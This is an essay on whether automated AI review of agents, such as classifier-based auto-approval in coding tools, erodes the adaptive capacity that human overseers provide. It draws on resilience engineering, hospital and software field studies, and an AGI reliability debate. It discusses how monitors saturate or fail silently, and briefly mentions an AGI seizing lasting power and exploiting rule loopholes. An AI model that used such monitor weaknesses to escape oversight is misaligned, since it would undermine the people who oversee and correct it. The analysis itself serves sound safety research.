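# Does automating human oversight of AI remove the adaptive capacity that keeps systems safe?

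## The question, its terms and the argument in four claims

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what AI systems do, judge it, and step in when something goes wrong. Much of AI governance depends on it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies often promise in their policies that a person reviews what an AI system produces. AI developers are now giving parts of this work to other AI systems, which approve actions, flag suspicious behaviour and investigate failures where a person used to.

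Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how organisations and their workers keep systems running in situations nobody planned for. Its researchers hold that complex systems stay safe partly because front-line workers notice and work around problems that no designer foresaw. If they are right, a company that replaces its human approvers and monitors may lose this ability, which was never in their job descriptions. The question is whether that loss is real, and whether an AI reviewer (an AI system that approves, flags or grades what another AI system does) can make up for it.

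### Why the question arises now

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. Agents do this quickly and at high volume. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can saturate, meaning that it runs out of capacity to respond before people can intervene. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the problem as one of span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can follow. A person who is legally responsible for a single agent is already stretched, and someone responsible for many is stretched much further.

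The usual emergency tools, such as a kill switch or a rollback, may achieve nothing once an agent has done something irreversible, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Close supervision also costs money and makes the agent less able to work on its own, which is what customers want from it. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen expects the same difficulty with oversight when AI systems carry out AI research, because findings will arrive too fast and in too great a volume for people to keep up.

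Developers have responded by using AI to check AI. According to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, from the news site Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to monitor other models' reasoning and to spot attempted misuse before coding agents became popular in late 2025. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) described how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could send its permission requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a similar arrangement would become the default for new sessions on several paid plans of its own coding agent.

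### Adaptive capacity and its neighbours

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and one of the founders of resilience engineering, defines adaptive capacity as the potential to change how one works (plans, models, habits) as the kinds of events one meets change. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) stresses that this potential exists before a disruption makes it necessary. Space shuttle mission control is the standard example. Its staff trained hard on anomalies while expecting the next one to match nothing they had practised, and they built up a general skill at handling the unfamiliar. A team can follow the plan all day and still have plenty of adaptive capacity, provided it keeps asking whether the plan fits.

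Ordinary performance therefore reveals little about adaptive capacity. Two control rooms with identical records over a quiet year may differ greatly in how well they could handle an emergency, and a manager who reduces the better one's capacity to match the other's will see no change in the figures until an emergency happens.

Woods (2015) sorts the meanings of "resilience" into four: rebound after a shock, robustness, the ability to stretch at one's limits when surprised (which Woods calls "graceful extensibility"), and the ability to keep adapting through many cycles of change. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* uses a looser working definition, under which a system is resilient if it can adjust before, during or after a disturbance and carry on with its task.

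A reliable system does its expected job consistently. A robust system also copes with disturbances, but only those that somebody modelled in advance. Resilience, as Woods uses the word, is the ability to cope with disturbances that nobody modelled, so a system can be "reliable and brittle", as Woods (2022) puts it in lecture slides also titled *Resilience is a Verb*. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines brittleness as the rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past its limits.

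A developer can measure an AI reviewer's recall, the share of bad cases it catches, on a prepared test set. High recall is good evidence of reliability and, if the cases vary widely, some evidence of robustness. It is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch a kind of failure nobody thought to include.

### Oversight and control

Oversight in the wide sense means watching and judging what a system does, with the ability to stop or correct it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call this "supervision" and divide it into control and oversight. Control is applied before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight, in their narrower sense, reviews what has already happened or operates at the level of management and policy. It works by detecting failures, repairing them, and giving people reasons to avoid the next one. To prevent harm, oversight needs a control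 to act through. For example, an alarm that summons a human cannot prevent harm if the human cannot stop the machine.

By these definitions, a programmer who approves each of a coding agent's commands is exercising control, whatever the feature is called, and a team that reads the logs the next morning is doing oversight. In most laws and policies, "human oversight" covers both. Developers are automating both, so this broader meaning is better for asking what automation removes.

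Manheim and Homewood argue that control needs either limits set beforehand or a person who judges on the spot what to allow. Preset limits are enough for a car's fuel injector, which runs too fast for anyone to watch and whose possible states engineers know. Adaptive capacity is needed when the context shifts or the machine's scope of action is open, because preset limits are then not enough. Both conditions apply to a general-purpose agent. An AI reviewer is an attempt at a third option, in which a machine makes the on-the-spot judgements instead of a person.

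### Four arrangements

"Automated oversight" covers arrangements that leave very different amounts of work to people.

In the mildest form of automation, AI assists a person who still makes every decision. In an example from the World Economic Forum's July 2026 essay *The oversight paradox*, a radiologist reads every scan while software marks possible anomalies.

AI can also filter what the human sees. OpenAI has described using reasoning models to search real conversations for those where users' reactions suggest that a model failed them, and to diagnose what went wrong. People who work from the results start with the failures the models flagged.

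A further step is for AI to decide cases itself and escalate some to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier model allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

Finally, AI can decide alone. In training from AI feedback, one model grades another's answers, and the grades are used in training without a person ruling on any individual grade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note an economic shift towards this method.

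Escalation keeps a person in the design, but that person may see very few requests. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed review and three ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. The AI reviewer chose which three requests reached the user, who would once have faced all 720.

### The four claims

The argument that automated oversight makes systems less safe has four steps.

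1. People keep complex systems safe by handling events that the designers did not foresee.
2. They can do so only while they have practice at the work, knowledge of the system's current state, spare time, and authority to act.
3. Automating oversight takes these things away.
4. AI reviewers do not supply a substitute.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. For example, if AI reviewers handle unforeseen situations as well as people did, the decay of human skill may be regrettable for other reasons, but it does not make the system less safe.

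The idea that people supply the missing safety comes from Woods, who credits "some people in some roles" and adds that their work is often invisible from a distance. This does not imply that everyone who approves a command supplies that safety, and much depends on which roles do.

The list of conditions draws on more than one source. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar list: reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. If any of these is missing, approval is mostly a formality. Formal authority may not be enough. Woods argues that people stop using their initiative when an organisation presses them to follow rules strictly, above all when it threatens to punish adaptations that look wrong in hindsight.

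Whether automation removes these conditions depends on the arrangement. The radiologist who reads every scan keeps the authority and at least the opportunity to practise. A user who sees three requests in 720 has lost most of that practice and much of their understanding of what the agent is doing. Automation ought to give people more spare time, another of the conditions, but Woods argues that organisations use improvements to do more, and to do it faster. Anthropic's own figures offer weak evidence of this. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more code changes. Keener programmers may have adopted it first, but at least some of the freed time has probably gone into producing more output that somebody has to oversee.

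The claim about substitutes is the least settled of the four. Woods wrote in 2018 that catching such surprises is "a fundamentally human capability", but this was an assertion rather than a test result, and it predates the current kind of AI reviewer. By December 2025, Woods's seminar slides on misbehaving AI agents listed ways to build networks of people and software agents that adapt before they saturate, which suggests a less absolute position (Woods, 2025). *Law at the Speed of AI* supports the claim on different grounds, arguing that an AI agent that monitors other agents is open to the same risks as they are, and that monitoring in any case identifies problems without preventing them. The UK AI Security Institute judges that existing oversight techniques largely work on today's systems. But it also counts more than twenty ways they could degrade, since they depend on features that future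 systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text. So even if an AI reviewer is an adequate substitute now, it may not remain one.

There is little direct evidence. According to the literature review in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from older fields such as aviation and medicine, and how well their lessons apply to AI is debatable.

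### The oversight paradox

The World Economic Forum essay, which carries its author's views and not the Forum's, is a concise, current statement of the worry. It argues that people must keep practising to stay competent at oversight, and that the AI system now does the work that gave them this practice. As the system becomes more capable, people hand more work to it and become less able to notice its errors, so better AI can mean weaker oversight.

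The essay names three forces. The first is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine that is usually right. In the essay's example, a radiologist drifts after the hundredth scan from evaluating the image to confirming the software's reading. The second is deskilling, as when a lawyer spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and loses the ability to notice a missing clause. The third is legal. A regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that the person can still tell when to do so.

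As evidence of how fast AI is improving, the essay cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. GPT-4's best result was 39% when the test appeared in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% in 2026. These figures show that machines are improving, but not that overseers are getting worse. The radiologist and the lawyer are illustrations, not findings. The essay also asserts, without measurements, that in many cases today the overseer could no longer do the job unaided.

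The reasoning also has a gap, since fewer errors can get through even as the overseer's skill fades. If a system errs in a fraction *e* of cases and its overseer misses a fraction *m* of those errors, errors get through at a rate of *e* × *m*. If a better model halves *e* while the overseer's fading skill raises *m* from 0.5 to 0.8, that rate still falls by a fifth. The paradox makes the system less safe if *m* rises by a larger factor than *e* falls, or if the remaining errors are the unusual and harmful ones. Resilience engineers would expect the second, which is the more serious concern.

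### The rival view

Defenders of automated review reply that human approval already provides little adaptive capacity. People who face a stream of mostly harmless requests stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most prompts are harmless. But when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers face a planted dangerous command, they caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier caught 89%. On this view, a human approver handling so many requests is what Manheim and Homewood call a veneer, with no adaptive capacity for automation to remove.

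Careful human review is not the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who, when approval requests become a nuisance, switch to a mode with no checks, write rules so broad that almost anything passes, or approve commands they do not understand. For these users, an AI reviewer replaces almost no review.

The rival view also reverses the argument about spare time. If AI reviewers take over the small approvals, people may have more attention for the decisions that need it, and automation would then protect adaptive capacity. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans, so people evidently do exercise judgement when the question is worth asking and does not come every few seconds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows that automated checks and restricted permissions could direct human attention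 to the decisions with the greatest potential impact.

This case is strong for approving commands but less strong for monitoring and investigation, where people have longer to think and a tired approver's low catch rate shows little. The planted command was also a recognisable danger, so the test measures how reliably people catch known dangers more than how they handle surprises. Both sides can cite the 13.6%. Supporters of the rival view can take it as evidence that human review at this volume never worked, but people worried about automation can see in it what happens to reviewers once a machine does the work and they only click to approve. When the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still advises users to review its actions themselves, which assumes they can still tell a bad change from a good one.

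## What resilience theory predicts when a task is automated

The fear that overseers lose their ability once a machine does the work is older than AI agents. Engineers and psychologists worked out much of the reasoning by the early 1980s, as computers took over the routine operation of industrial plants and aircraft. Resilience engineers later extended it to all kinds of organisations. Their theory gives good reasons to think that overseers need practice and current knowledge and that automation removes both, but much less reason to think that only people can do the job.

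### Bainbridge's ironies

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and so automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that few designers give much thought to supporting. Mostly the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

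An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skills, which decline without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may control the process like a beginner. They also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

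Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. If so, how well operators perform in the first years after automation is a poor guide to how well later operators will perform.

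Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran a process by hand kept predictions and half-made decisions in their heads, and some came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do that. A takeover usually means that something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation has reduced their skill and the emergency adds to their workload.

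Watching is no easier, because experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring a written log is a weak remedy, because operators can copy down numbers without taking them in. There is also a problem in principle with installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

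An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for the drift it causes, so the readings look normal until the controller can correct no further. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

The paper suggests modest remedies: operators could run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce an unknown fault, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Operators who deal with alarms all day get this practice at work. The most successful automated systems rarely need an operator to intervene, so they may require the most spending on training.

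Bainbridge's argument applies closely to AI oversight, and the Codex user who sees three requests in 720 is in much the same position as these operators. But some of the argument also supports automating oversight. If nobody can watch a quiet display for a whole shift, people who monitored AI agents that way were never much of a safeguard. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted an automatic response with no human involved. Not every experiment in the paper showed harm, either. Pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

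Bainbridge was also writing about machines that followed fully specified rules, while people used their intelligence to handle cases the rules didn't cover. An AI reviewer can judge cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Like the older machines, it takes practice away from people, but it may also leave them fewer hard cases.

### The substitution myth

Designers have often divided work using lists of what people do better and what machines do better, which engineers call MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that refining the lists will not help, because they assume that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills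 and routines. They would rather ask how people and machines can work together.

Suppose a company gives an AI reviewer the job of approving a coding agent's commands. This takes one task away from the programmer but adds others. The programmer now has to decide which commands the reviewer may rule on, learn where it is unreliable, and reconstruct an unfamiliar session whenever a request still reaches them. Approving commands by hand was tedious, but it was also how the programmer kept track of what the agent was doing.

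Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. The source was a conference talk, so the evidence is weak, but it shows how a sensible division of tasks can fail.

The objection shows that automating approvals will have side effects, but not that they will be bad. A programmer who no longer approves commands might read the agent's plans more carefully. Only observation can settle whether the programmer's new job is better or worse for safety.

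### Graceful extensibility

Woods published his theory of graceful extensibility in 2018 to explain why some systems keep adapting for years while others adapt once and later collapse. He assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops, and from these assumptions he derives ten general statements, called proto-theorems, about "units" that adapt. A unit can be a person, a team or a company.

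In resilience theory, every unit can handle only a limited range of events, and some events will fall outside that range. A unit is brittle if it can't extend its range as it nears the limit. Capacity for manoeuvre is the unused part of this range, and a unit is saturated when it has none left. Woods defines the risk of saturation by comparing the remaining capacity with what current and coming events will require. For example, two spare nurses may be plenty on a quiet night but far too few after a train crash.

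A second group concerns networks. No unit has enough range of its own, so each depends on its neighbours, which can add to its capacity or use it up. Woods calls the willingness to lend capacity "reciprocity". A team gives up some of its time to help another and trusts that the other will do the same later. Organisations discourage this when they judge each team only on its own targets.

The remaining statements describe constraints that apply to every unit. A unit needs different abilities to perform well far from its limits and to extend its capacity near them, and these abilities compete for resources. Each unit sees events from one position and learns more by comparing its view with those of other units. Units usually misjudge their own capacity, so they have to keep correcting their estimates.

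People who handle trouble well make it look easy, which Woods calls the law of fluency. A manager who automates their work can therefore remove adaptive capacity without knowing it was in use.

Bainbridge wanted machines to fail visibly, and Woods wants systems that keep adapting as they approach their limits. A machine can meet both aims if it alerts the people and systems it works with when it is near its limit. Bainbridge warned about controllers that keep compensating without giving any signal.

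### Three ways to fail

Woods and Branlat (2011), in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe three patterns, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

The simplest pattern of failure is falling behind, or "decompensation", in which problems multiply faster than the system can respond until it has nothing left to respond with. A fire commander who waits until the need for more crews is certain usually asks too late, so commanders try to keep some crews in reserve. Woods pairs each pattern with a skill that offsets it, and the skill for decompensation is anticipation.

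Units can also work at cross-purposes, each doing something sensible that makes another's job harder. Two fire crews spraying a building from opposite sides can endanger each other. In AI oversight, a product team might raise the number of agents to meet its target just as the review team runs out of time. Coordinating across teams and levels of management is the skill that offsets this problem.

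Finally, a system can keep relying on methods that used to work. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Under pressure to keep to its production goals, NASA had discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. Learning from small surprises before a large one occurs offsets this risk. An AI reviewer is exposed to the same failure if its developer tests it only against last year's attacks.

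### A worked example

In a hypothetical review office, fifty cases arrive every hour. Ten reviewers can each handle ten an hour, so the office can handle a hundred. The company installs an AI filter that settles 98% of cases and escalates the other 2%, or one an hour. Since one person can easily handle that, the company cuts the staff to one reviewer.

Then something new happens, and the filter escalates 40% of the cases because it does not recognise many of them. This sends twenty cases an hour to a lone reviewer who can handle ten.

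| Arrangement | Human capacity per hour | Normal load per hour | Load in the event | Backlog in the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, no filter | 100 | 50 | 50 | None |
| Ten reviewers with the filter | 100 | 1 | 20 | None |
| One reviewer with the filter | 10 | 1 | 20 | Grows by 10 an hour |

The staff cut caused the harm. The filter handled unfamiliar cases as it should, and the original ten reviewers would have had little trouble with them. The company would not have seen the problem in its usual figures. The ten reviewers were busy half the time, while the one who remained was busy a tenth of the time and looked underworked, even though spare capacity had fallen from fifty cases an hour to nine.

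If the event lasts four hours, forty cases are waiting when it ends, and the reviewer needs about four and a half more hours to clear them. A reviewer who has lost skill through lack of practice and handles only five cases an hour falls behind faster, by fifteen cases an hour.

The company has cheaper options than rehiring everyone. Five practised reviewers on call would be enough, because even a filter that escalated every case would send them only fifty an hour. The company could also halve the intake to twenty-five cases an hour during the event. The filter would then escalate ten an hour, which is exactly as many as one person can handle.

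Now suppose the filter fails silently. The same twenty cases an hour need a person, but the filter does not recognise them as unusual and still escalates only one case an hour. At least nineteen bad cases an hour go through. No backlog forms, and the reviewer's workload stays low. Restoring the other nine reviewers would not help if they also saw only what the filter escalated.

Here, what the reviewer looks at matters more than the number of reviewers. The lone reviewer has time for nine more cases an hour. If nineteen of the forty-nine cases that the filter passed are bad, a random sample of nine has a more than 99% chance of including at least one in the first hour. The reviewer still has to recognise the bad case, which depends on the practice and knowledge that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. A rarer failure would also take much longer to find. But a company that keeps reviewers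 only to answer escalations has prepared for visible failures but not for silent ones, which are probably worse.

### Nothing in the theory requires a human

Woods meant the theory to be general. The blog post *Plus c’est la même chose, plus ça change* quotes his requirement that any such theory should work for "a unit at any scale". An abstract for the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Conference Plenary Lecture* describes graceful extensibility as a need of "biological, cognitive, and human systems". Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, recommends adapting before saturation to reduce brittleness "in all agents at all scales".

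An autopilot can be a unit, and engineers have measured its capacity for manoeuvre. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, define it by how far an aircraft's actuators, the devices that move its control surfaces, are from their physical limits. If *u* is the control input and *L* is the largest input the actuator can deliver, the remaining capacity is

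*c* = 1 − |*u*| / *L*

An actuator working at 80% of its limit has 0.2 of its capacity left. With several actuators, the measure uses the smallest remaining capacity at each moment. For a whole flight, it is the root mean square (a kind of average) of those smallest values from the start of the fault, divided by a target value.

Eraslan and colleagues used this quantity to improve the handover between autopilot and pilot. Autopilots normally disengage when they can no longer cope, which may be the worst moment for a pilot to take over. In one alternative, the pilot monitors the remaining capacity and uses it to decide when to take over. In another, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot gives it two estimates about the fault and how far to relax the flight's goals. In simulations with an airline pilot and several trained students, these arrangements kept the aircraft closer to its intended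 path and preserved more capacity. The group was small, but human judgement helped in the second arrangement even though the autopilot kept control.

So the claim that AI reviewers cannot substitute for people does not follow from the theory without a further premise about what machines can do. Woods has asserted one, that catching surprises is fundamentally human, but none of the ten statements contains it.

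Woods also gives a more specific reason for doubt, borrowed from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In 1950 Wiener warned about literal-minded machines, which act correctly according to their model of the world but cannot detect when the world no longer matches it. The filter that fails silently is an example. Tests can show better than theory whether current AI reviewers have this flaw.

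"Capacity" can mean how much work reviewers can handle or how wide a range of events they can recognise. A company can usually handle more work by running more copies of an AI reviewer, and could have cleared the backlog in the invented example that way. More copies do not help with an event that none of them recognises. People take longer to add, but they differ from one another in what they notice. If the agent and all its reviewers share the same blind spots, they can give each other little help when something unexpected happens, and a different kind of reviewer would be valuable. That reviewer could be a person or an AI system built differently, so the statements about networks support a weaker claim than the argument needs.

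### What would count against it

Capacity for manoeuvre is easy to calculate for an actuator because the manufacturer knows its limit, but nobody knows a review team's limit in the same way. Woods accepts that a system's boundary is uncertain and keeps moving, and that the people responsible for the system tend to be overconfident about where the boundary lies. This may well be true, but it makes capacity for manoeuvre hard to measure before an emergency, when a manager needs to know it.

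The theory is also hard to refute unless someone has measured an organisation's adaptive capacity in advance. If the organisation runs for years without a serious failure, a defender can say that people were quietly adapting, since skilled adaptation is hard to see. If it collapses, the defender can say that it was brittle. The theory's two assumptions don't make it easier to test, because almost nobody doubts that resources are finite and that things change.

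The narrower predictions are the useful ones because experiments can test them. Bainbridge's account implies that people who have only been monitoring will take over less well than people who have been in control, and that the gap will widen the longer they go without practice. Woods's account implies that if two teams do equally well in ordinary conditions, the one with less in reserve will do worse when demand exceeds what was planned for. If monitors took over just as well as practised operators, that would be strong evidence against the claim that oversight depends on practice.

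### High-reliability engineering and advanced AI

If adaptive capacity is hard to measure, a developer might prefer to make AI systems dependable enough not to need it. That is roughly the aim of high-reliability engineering, which is used for missile guidance and spacecraft. Its engineers try to foresee the conditions a device will meet, whereas resilience engineering deals with what happens when conditions arise that nobody foresaw.

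In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, doubts that the method transfers. It requires engineers to know exactly what the device should do and in what conditions. They also need a model that predicts the device's performance from the properties of its parts, and they compare that model with simulations, laboratory tests and, finally, realistic full-scale tests. The tests should produce plenty of data, not just a pass or fail, because a mismatch with the model can reveal something nobody had thought of. Byrnes's former colleagues built an instrument this way for the Parker Solar Probe, and it worked the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere.

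Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised safety researchers for rejecting other professions' practices and called for specifications hundreds of pages long. The dispute concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Byrnes pictures as an AI that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for Amazon's later cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. Such an AI would be valuable because it did things nobody could specify.

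Byrnes still thinks something like the old methods is necessary. Such systems will have to behave well the first time they have the chance to seize lasting power, without a prior test, and Byrnes knows no other way to get something new right on the first try. The specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes admits not knowing how to write one.

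One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do. Byrnes replies that a capable system would find loopholes in any literal list, and that if it reliably followed the spirit of the rules, one rule against doing bad things would be enough. Another answer is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn by trial and error. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by first testing one a tenth of the size, which may go well and reveal nothing about the larger bomb.

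One commenter objected that much of the safety work on today's chatbots consists of writing long specifications. Another wanted very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a single model response that resists a certain kind of hack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. He thought language models were more reliable than robust, and that nobody had yet made one that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

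A more promising reply was that if a data centre runs thousands of AI systems and 99.9% of them behave well, the task resembles building a reliable institution out of unreliable people, and engineers know a good deal about redundancy. The same commenter conceded that somebody still has to watch the watchers. Redundancy also works poorly when all the copies fail in the same way. Other comments recommended the methods of safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which focus on the dangerous states a system must never enter and so do not require a description of everything it should do. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also draws on critical systems such as aircraft flight control for lessons that could support AI companies' safety frameworks.

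Byrnes's argument partly supports the resilience engineers' view of oversight. If nobody can specify in advance what an advanced AI should do, something has to deal with unforeseen situations while it runs. But Byrnes also expects these systems to act at a scale and speed that people could not follow, so human overseers would not be able to do this.

Troynikov, another commenter, suggests applying reliability engineering to what stays predictable, such as the computing power and electricity an AI needs. Engineers could build a very dependable switch that cuts the power to a data centre without knowing when anyone would want to use it. That is probably right, but it leaves open who or what would recognise in time that an unfamiliar situation called for the switch.

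## Field studies of how frontline workers absorb the unexpected

Researchers have studied whether people in real workplaces do what Woods credits them with by watching emergency departments fill up, going through chat logs with engineers after a failure, and asking pilots about flights that did not go to plan. These studies are the main evidence for the first of the four claims, that people keep complex systems safe by handling events the designers did not foresee. They show in detail how people adapt, but provide much less evidence of how much safety this adds.

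### Finding a bed in a full hospital

An intensive care unit often has no free bed when another patient needs one. "Being Bumpable", a study by Richard Cook, a physician who studied how hospitals fail, examines how staff find one anyway. A bumpable patient is one who could move to an ordinary ward at short notice if somebody sicker arrived. *Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, describes identifying these patients in advance as a critical duty of the "bedmeister", who manages the unit's beds. A unit with two bumpable patients has more capacity for manoeuvre than a unit with none, although both report zero empty beds.

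This work matters because, when a hospital is full, one patient's delay can hold up others with unrelated conditions. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, traced one such chain in a large American hospital. A surgical team was finishing a routine operation on patient A but could not clear the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. Patient B was in the recovery room because no intensive-care bed was free. Patient C had the intensive-care bed that B needed but was well enough for an ordinary ward, where patient D had the bed that C needed. D was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him.

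The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators coped by pairing each new surgical patient with someone they expected to leave around the time the bed would be needed. This kept operations going, but surgeons were now starting them based on a forecast that a bed would be free. In another case, a team anaesthetised a patient and then called off the operation because the patient due to leave intensive care had got worse and no bed would come free.

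Woods's law of fluency, that skilled work looks easy, applies to insiders too. In a chapter that accompanies Cook's study, Woods and Erik Hollnagel, another founder of resilience engineering, explain that adaptations become a standard part of the job, so even the staff no longer think them worth mentioning. What staff say they do then differs from what an observer sees them do. A hospital that asked its bedmeister for a list of tasks before automating bed allocation might never hear about bumpable patients.

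Relias Media's *ICU Bed Availability Appears to Influence Goals of Care* gives some indication of what the improvising achieves. It reports on hospital patients who deteriorated so badly that staff called the medical emergency team. When intensive care had no free beds, these patients were about 90% more likely to have their goals of care (what treatment should try to achieve) changed than when it had more than two. Hospital mortality stayed between 32% and 35% however many beds were free. Staff may have absorbed the shortage by choosing well who needed a bed, or perhaps the extra beds would have saved few of these patients anyway. Either way, the shortage seems to have changed the care some patients received, which the mortality figure does not show.

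### An emergency department in free fall

Nemeth, Wears and colleagues, in *Minding the Gaps*, describe one evening in a large American emergency department. The department had a separate unit for "boarders", admitted patients waiting for a hospital bed. When the evening shift began at 15:00, there were 43 boarders. Twenty-eight filled the unit, and the other 15 lay in the acute care areas and the hallway. Patients on ventilators occupied all four critical-care bays in the acute unit.

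During the handover, an ambulance brought in another critically ill patient. Five more arrived over the next four hours, along with many seriously ill patients. Staff ran out of stretchers and sat new patients on chairs near the nursing station. Critically ill patients had to go where the right equipment was, so staff had to move the patients already there through a crowd at very short notice.

Nemeth and colleagues group staff responses in this department into four levels. On an ordinary day, staff make small adjustments that nobody notices. As demand rises, somebody recognises that the department is falling behind and finds extra resources, such as hallway space. At the third level, the whole department stops treating anything that is not life-threatening. The fourth is a complete reorganisation for a disaster, which hospitals hesitate to begin without an obvious outside trigger.

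That evening the staff reached the third level. They later described it as "free fall", because they no longer knew how many patients they had or what was wrong with them. By about 22:00 they again knew who was there and where, and had at least a vague idea of each patient's problem. Nemeth and colleagues know of no adverse event connected with the episode. This is only weak evidence that no patient was harmed, because staff who have lost track of their patients are less likely to notice harm to one of them.

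Use of the hallway had begun as an emergency measure several years earlier and had since become normal, so part of the department's reserve was already in use before the first ambulance arrived. The staff at least knew they were in trouble, because they could see patients on chairs. Someone who has lost track of fifty AI agents may see no such sign, since an agent doing the wrong thing can look as busy as one doing the right thing.

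Smaller improvisations are common. For *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments*, Morrison watched resident physicians deal with several acutely ill patients arriving at once and found that the physicians regularly improvised their response.

### Three software failures

Software engineers who keep large websites running have the job most like overseeing AI agents, because they too watch a fast, complicated system through screens. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports on a workshop of about twenty people in New York in March 2017, named after the blizzard that stranded many of them. The participants included engineers from the online marketplace Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX. Researchers from Ohio State University, who had spent weeks on site with the companies over the previous year, led the discussion. Each company's team chose a failure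 to present and took questions from the others.

In one case, engineers setting up a single test server changed an installation script so that it fetched the newest version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. An automatic updater picked up the change and began installing the new version on several hundred live servers, where it failed to start. Because the updates went out in stages, performance declined gradually, and the team had to judge how many machines it could lose while still looking for the cause. Some of its monitoring tools also needed Apache and failed. The site survived partly by luck, because the updater was broken on a few servers and they kept running the old version.

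Another team lost the system that hundreds of teams in the company used to build and test their code. The engineers deleted dead machines, restarted the service and raised its limits, but the trouble kept coming back. Then they noticed errors in a message queue that an outside supplier ran for them, and learned that the supplier had just had a capacity problem in the same data centre. The supplier's console showed the queue as healthy, and the supplier said its service was not to blame. The engineers moved to a new queue anyway, which fixed the problem. They would normally have made such a change through the build system itself, but they had a fallback ready.

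The remaining case began with a server so slow that the simplest command took minutes, though the engineers could find nothing wrong with it. The cause was a downstream log-processing program that had become erratic and was holding up messages from the server. This would have done little harm if the company had not also installed a tool to record every command its operators typed, for compliance audits and incident reviews. Each command now hung while this oversight tool tried to write its record, which obstructed the people trying to make the repair.

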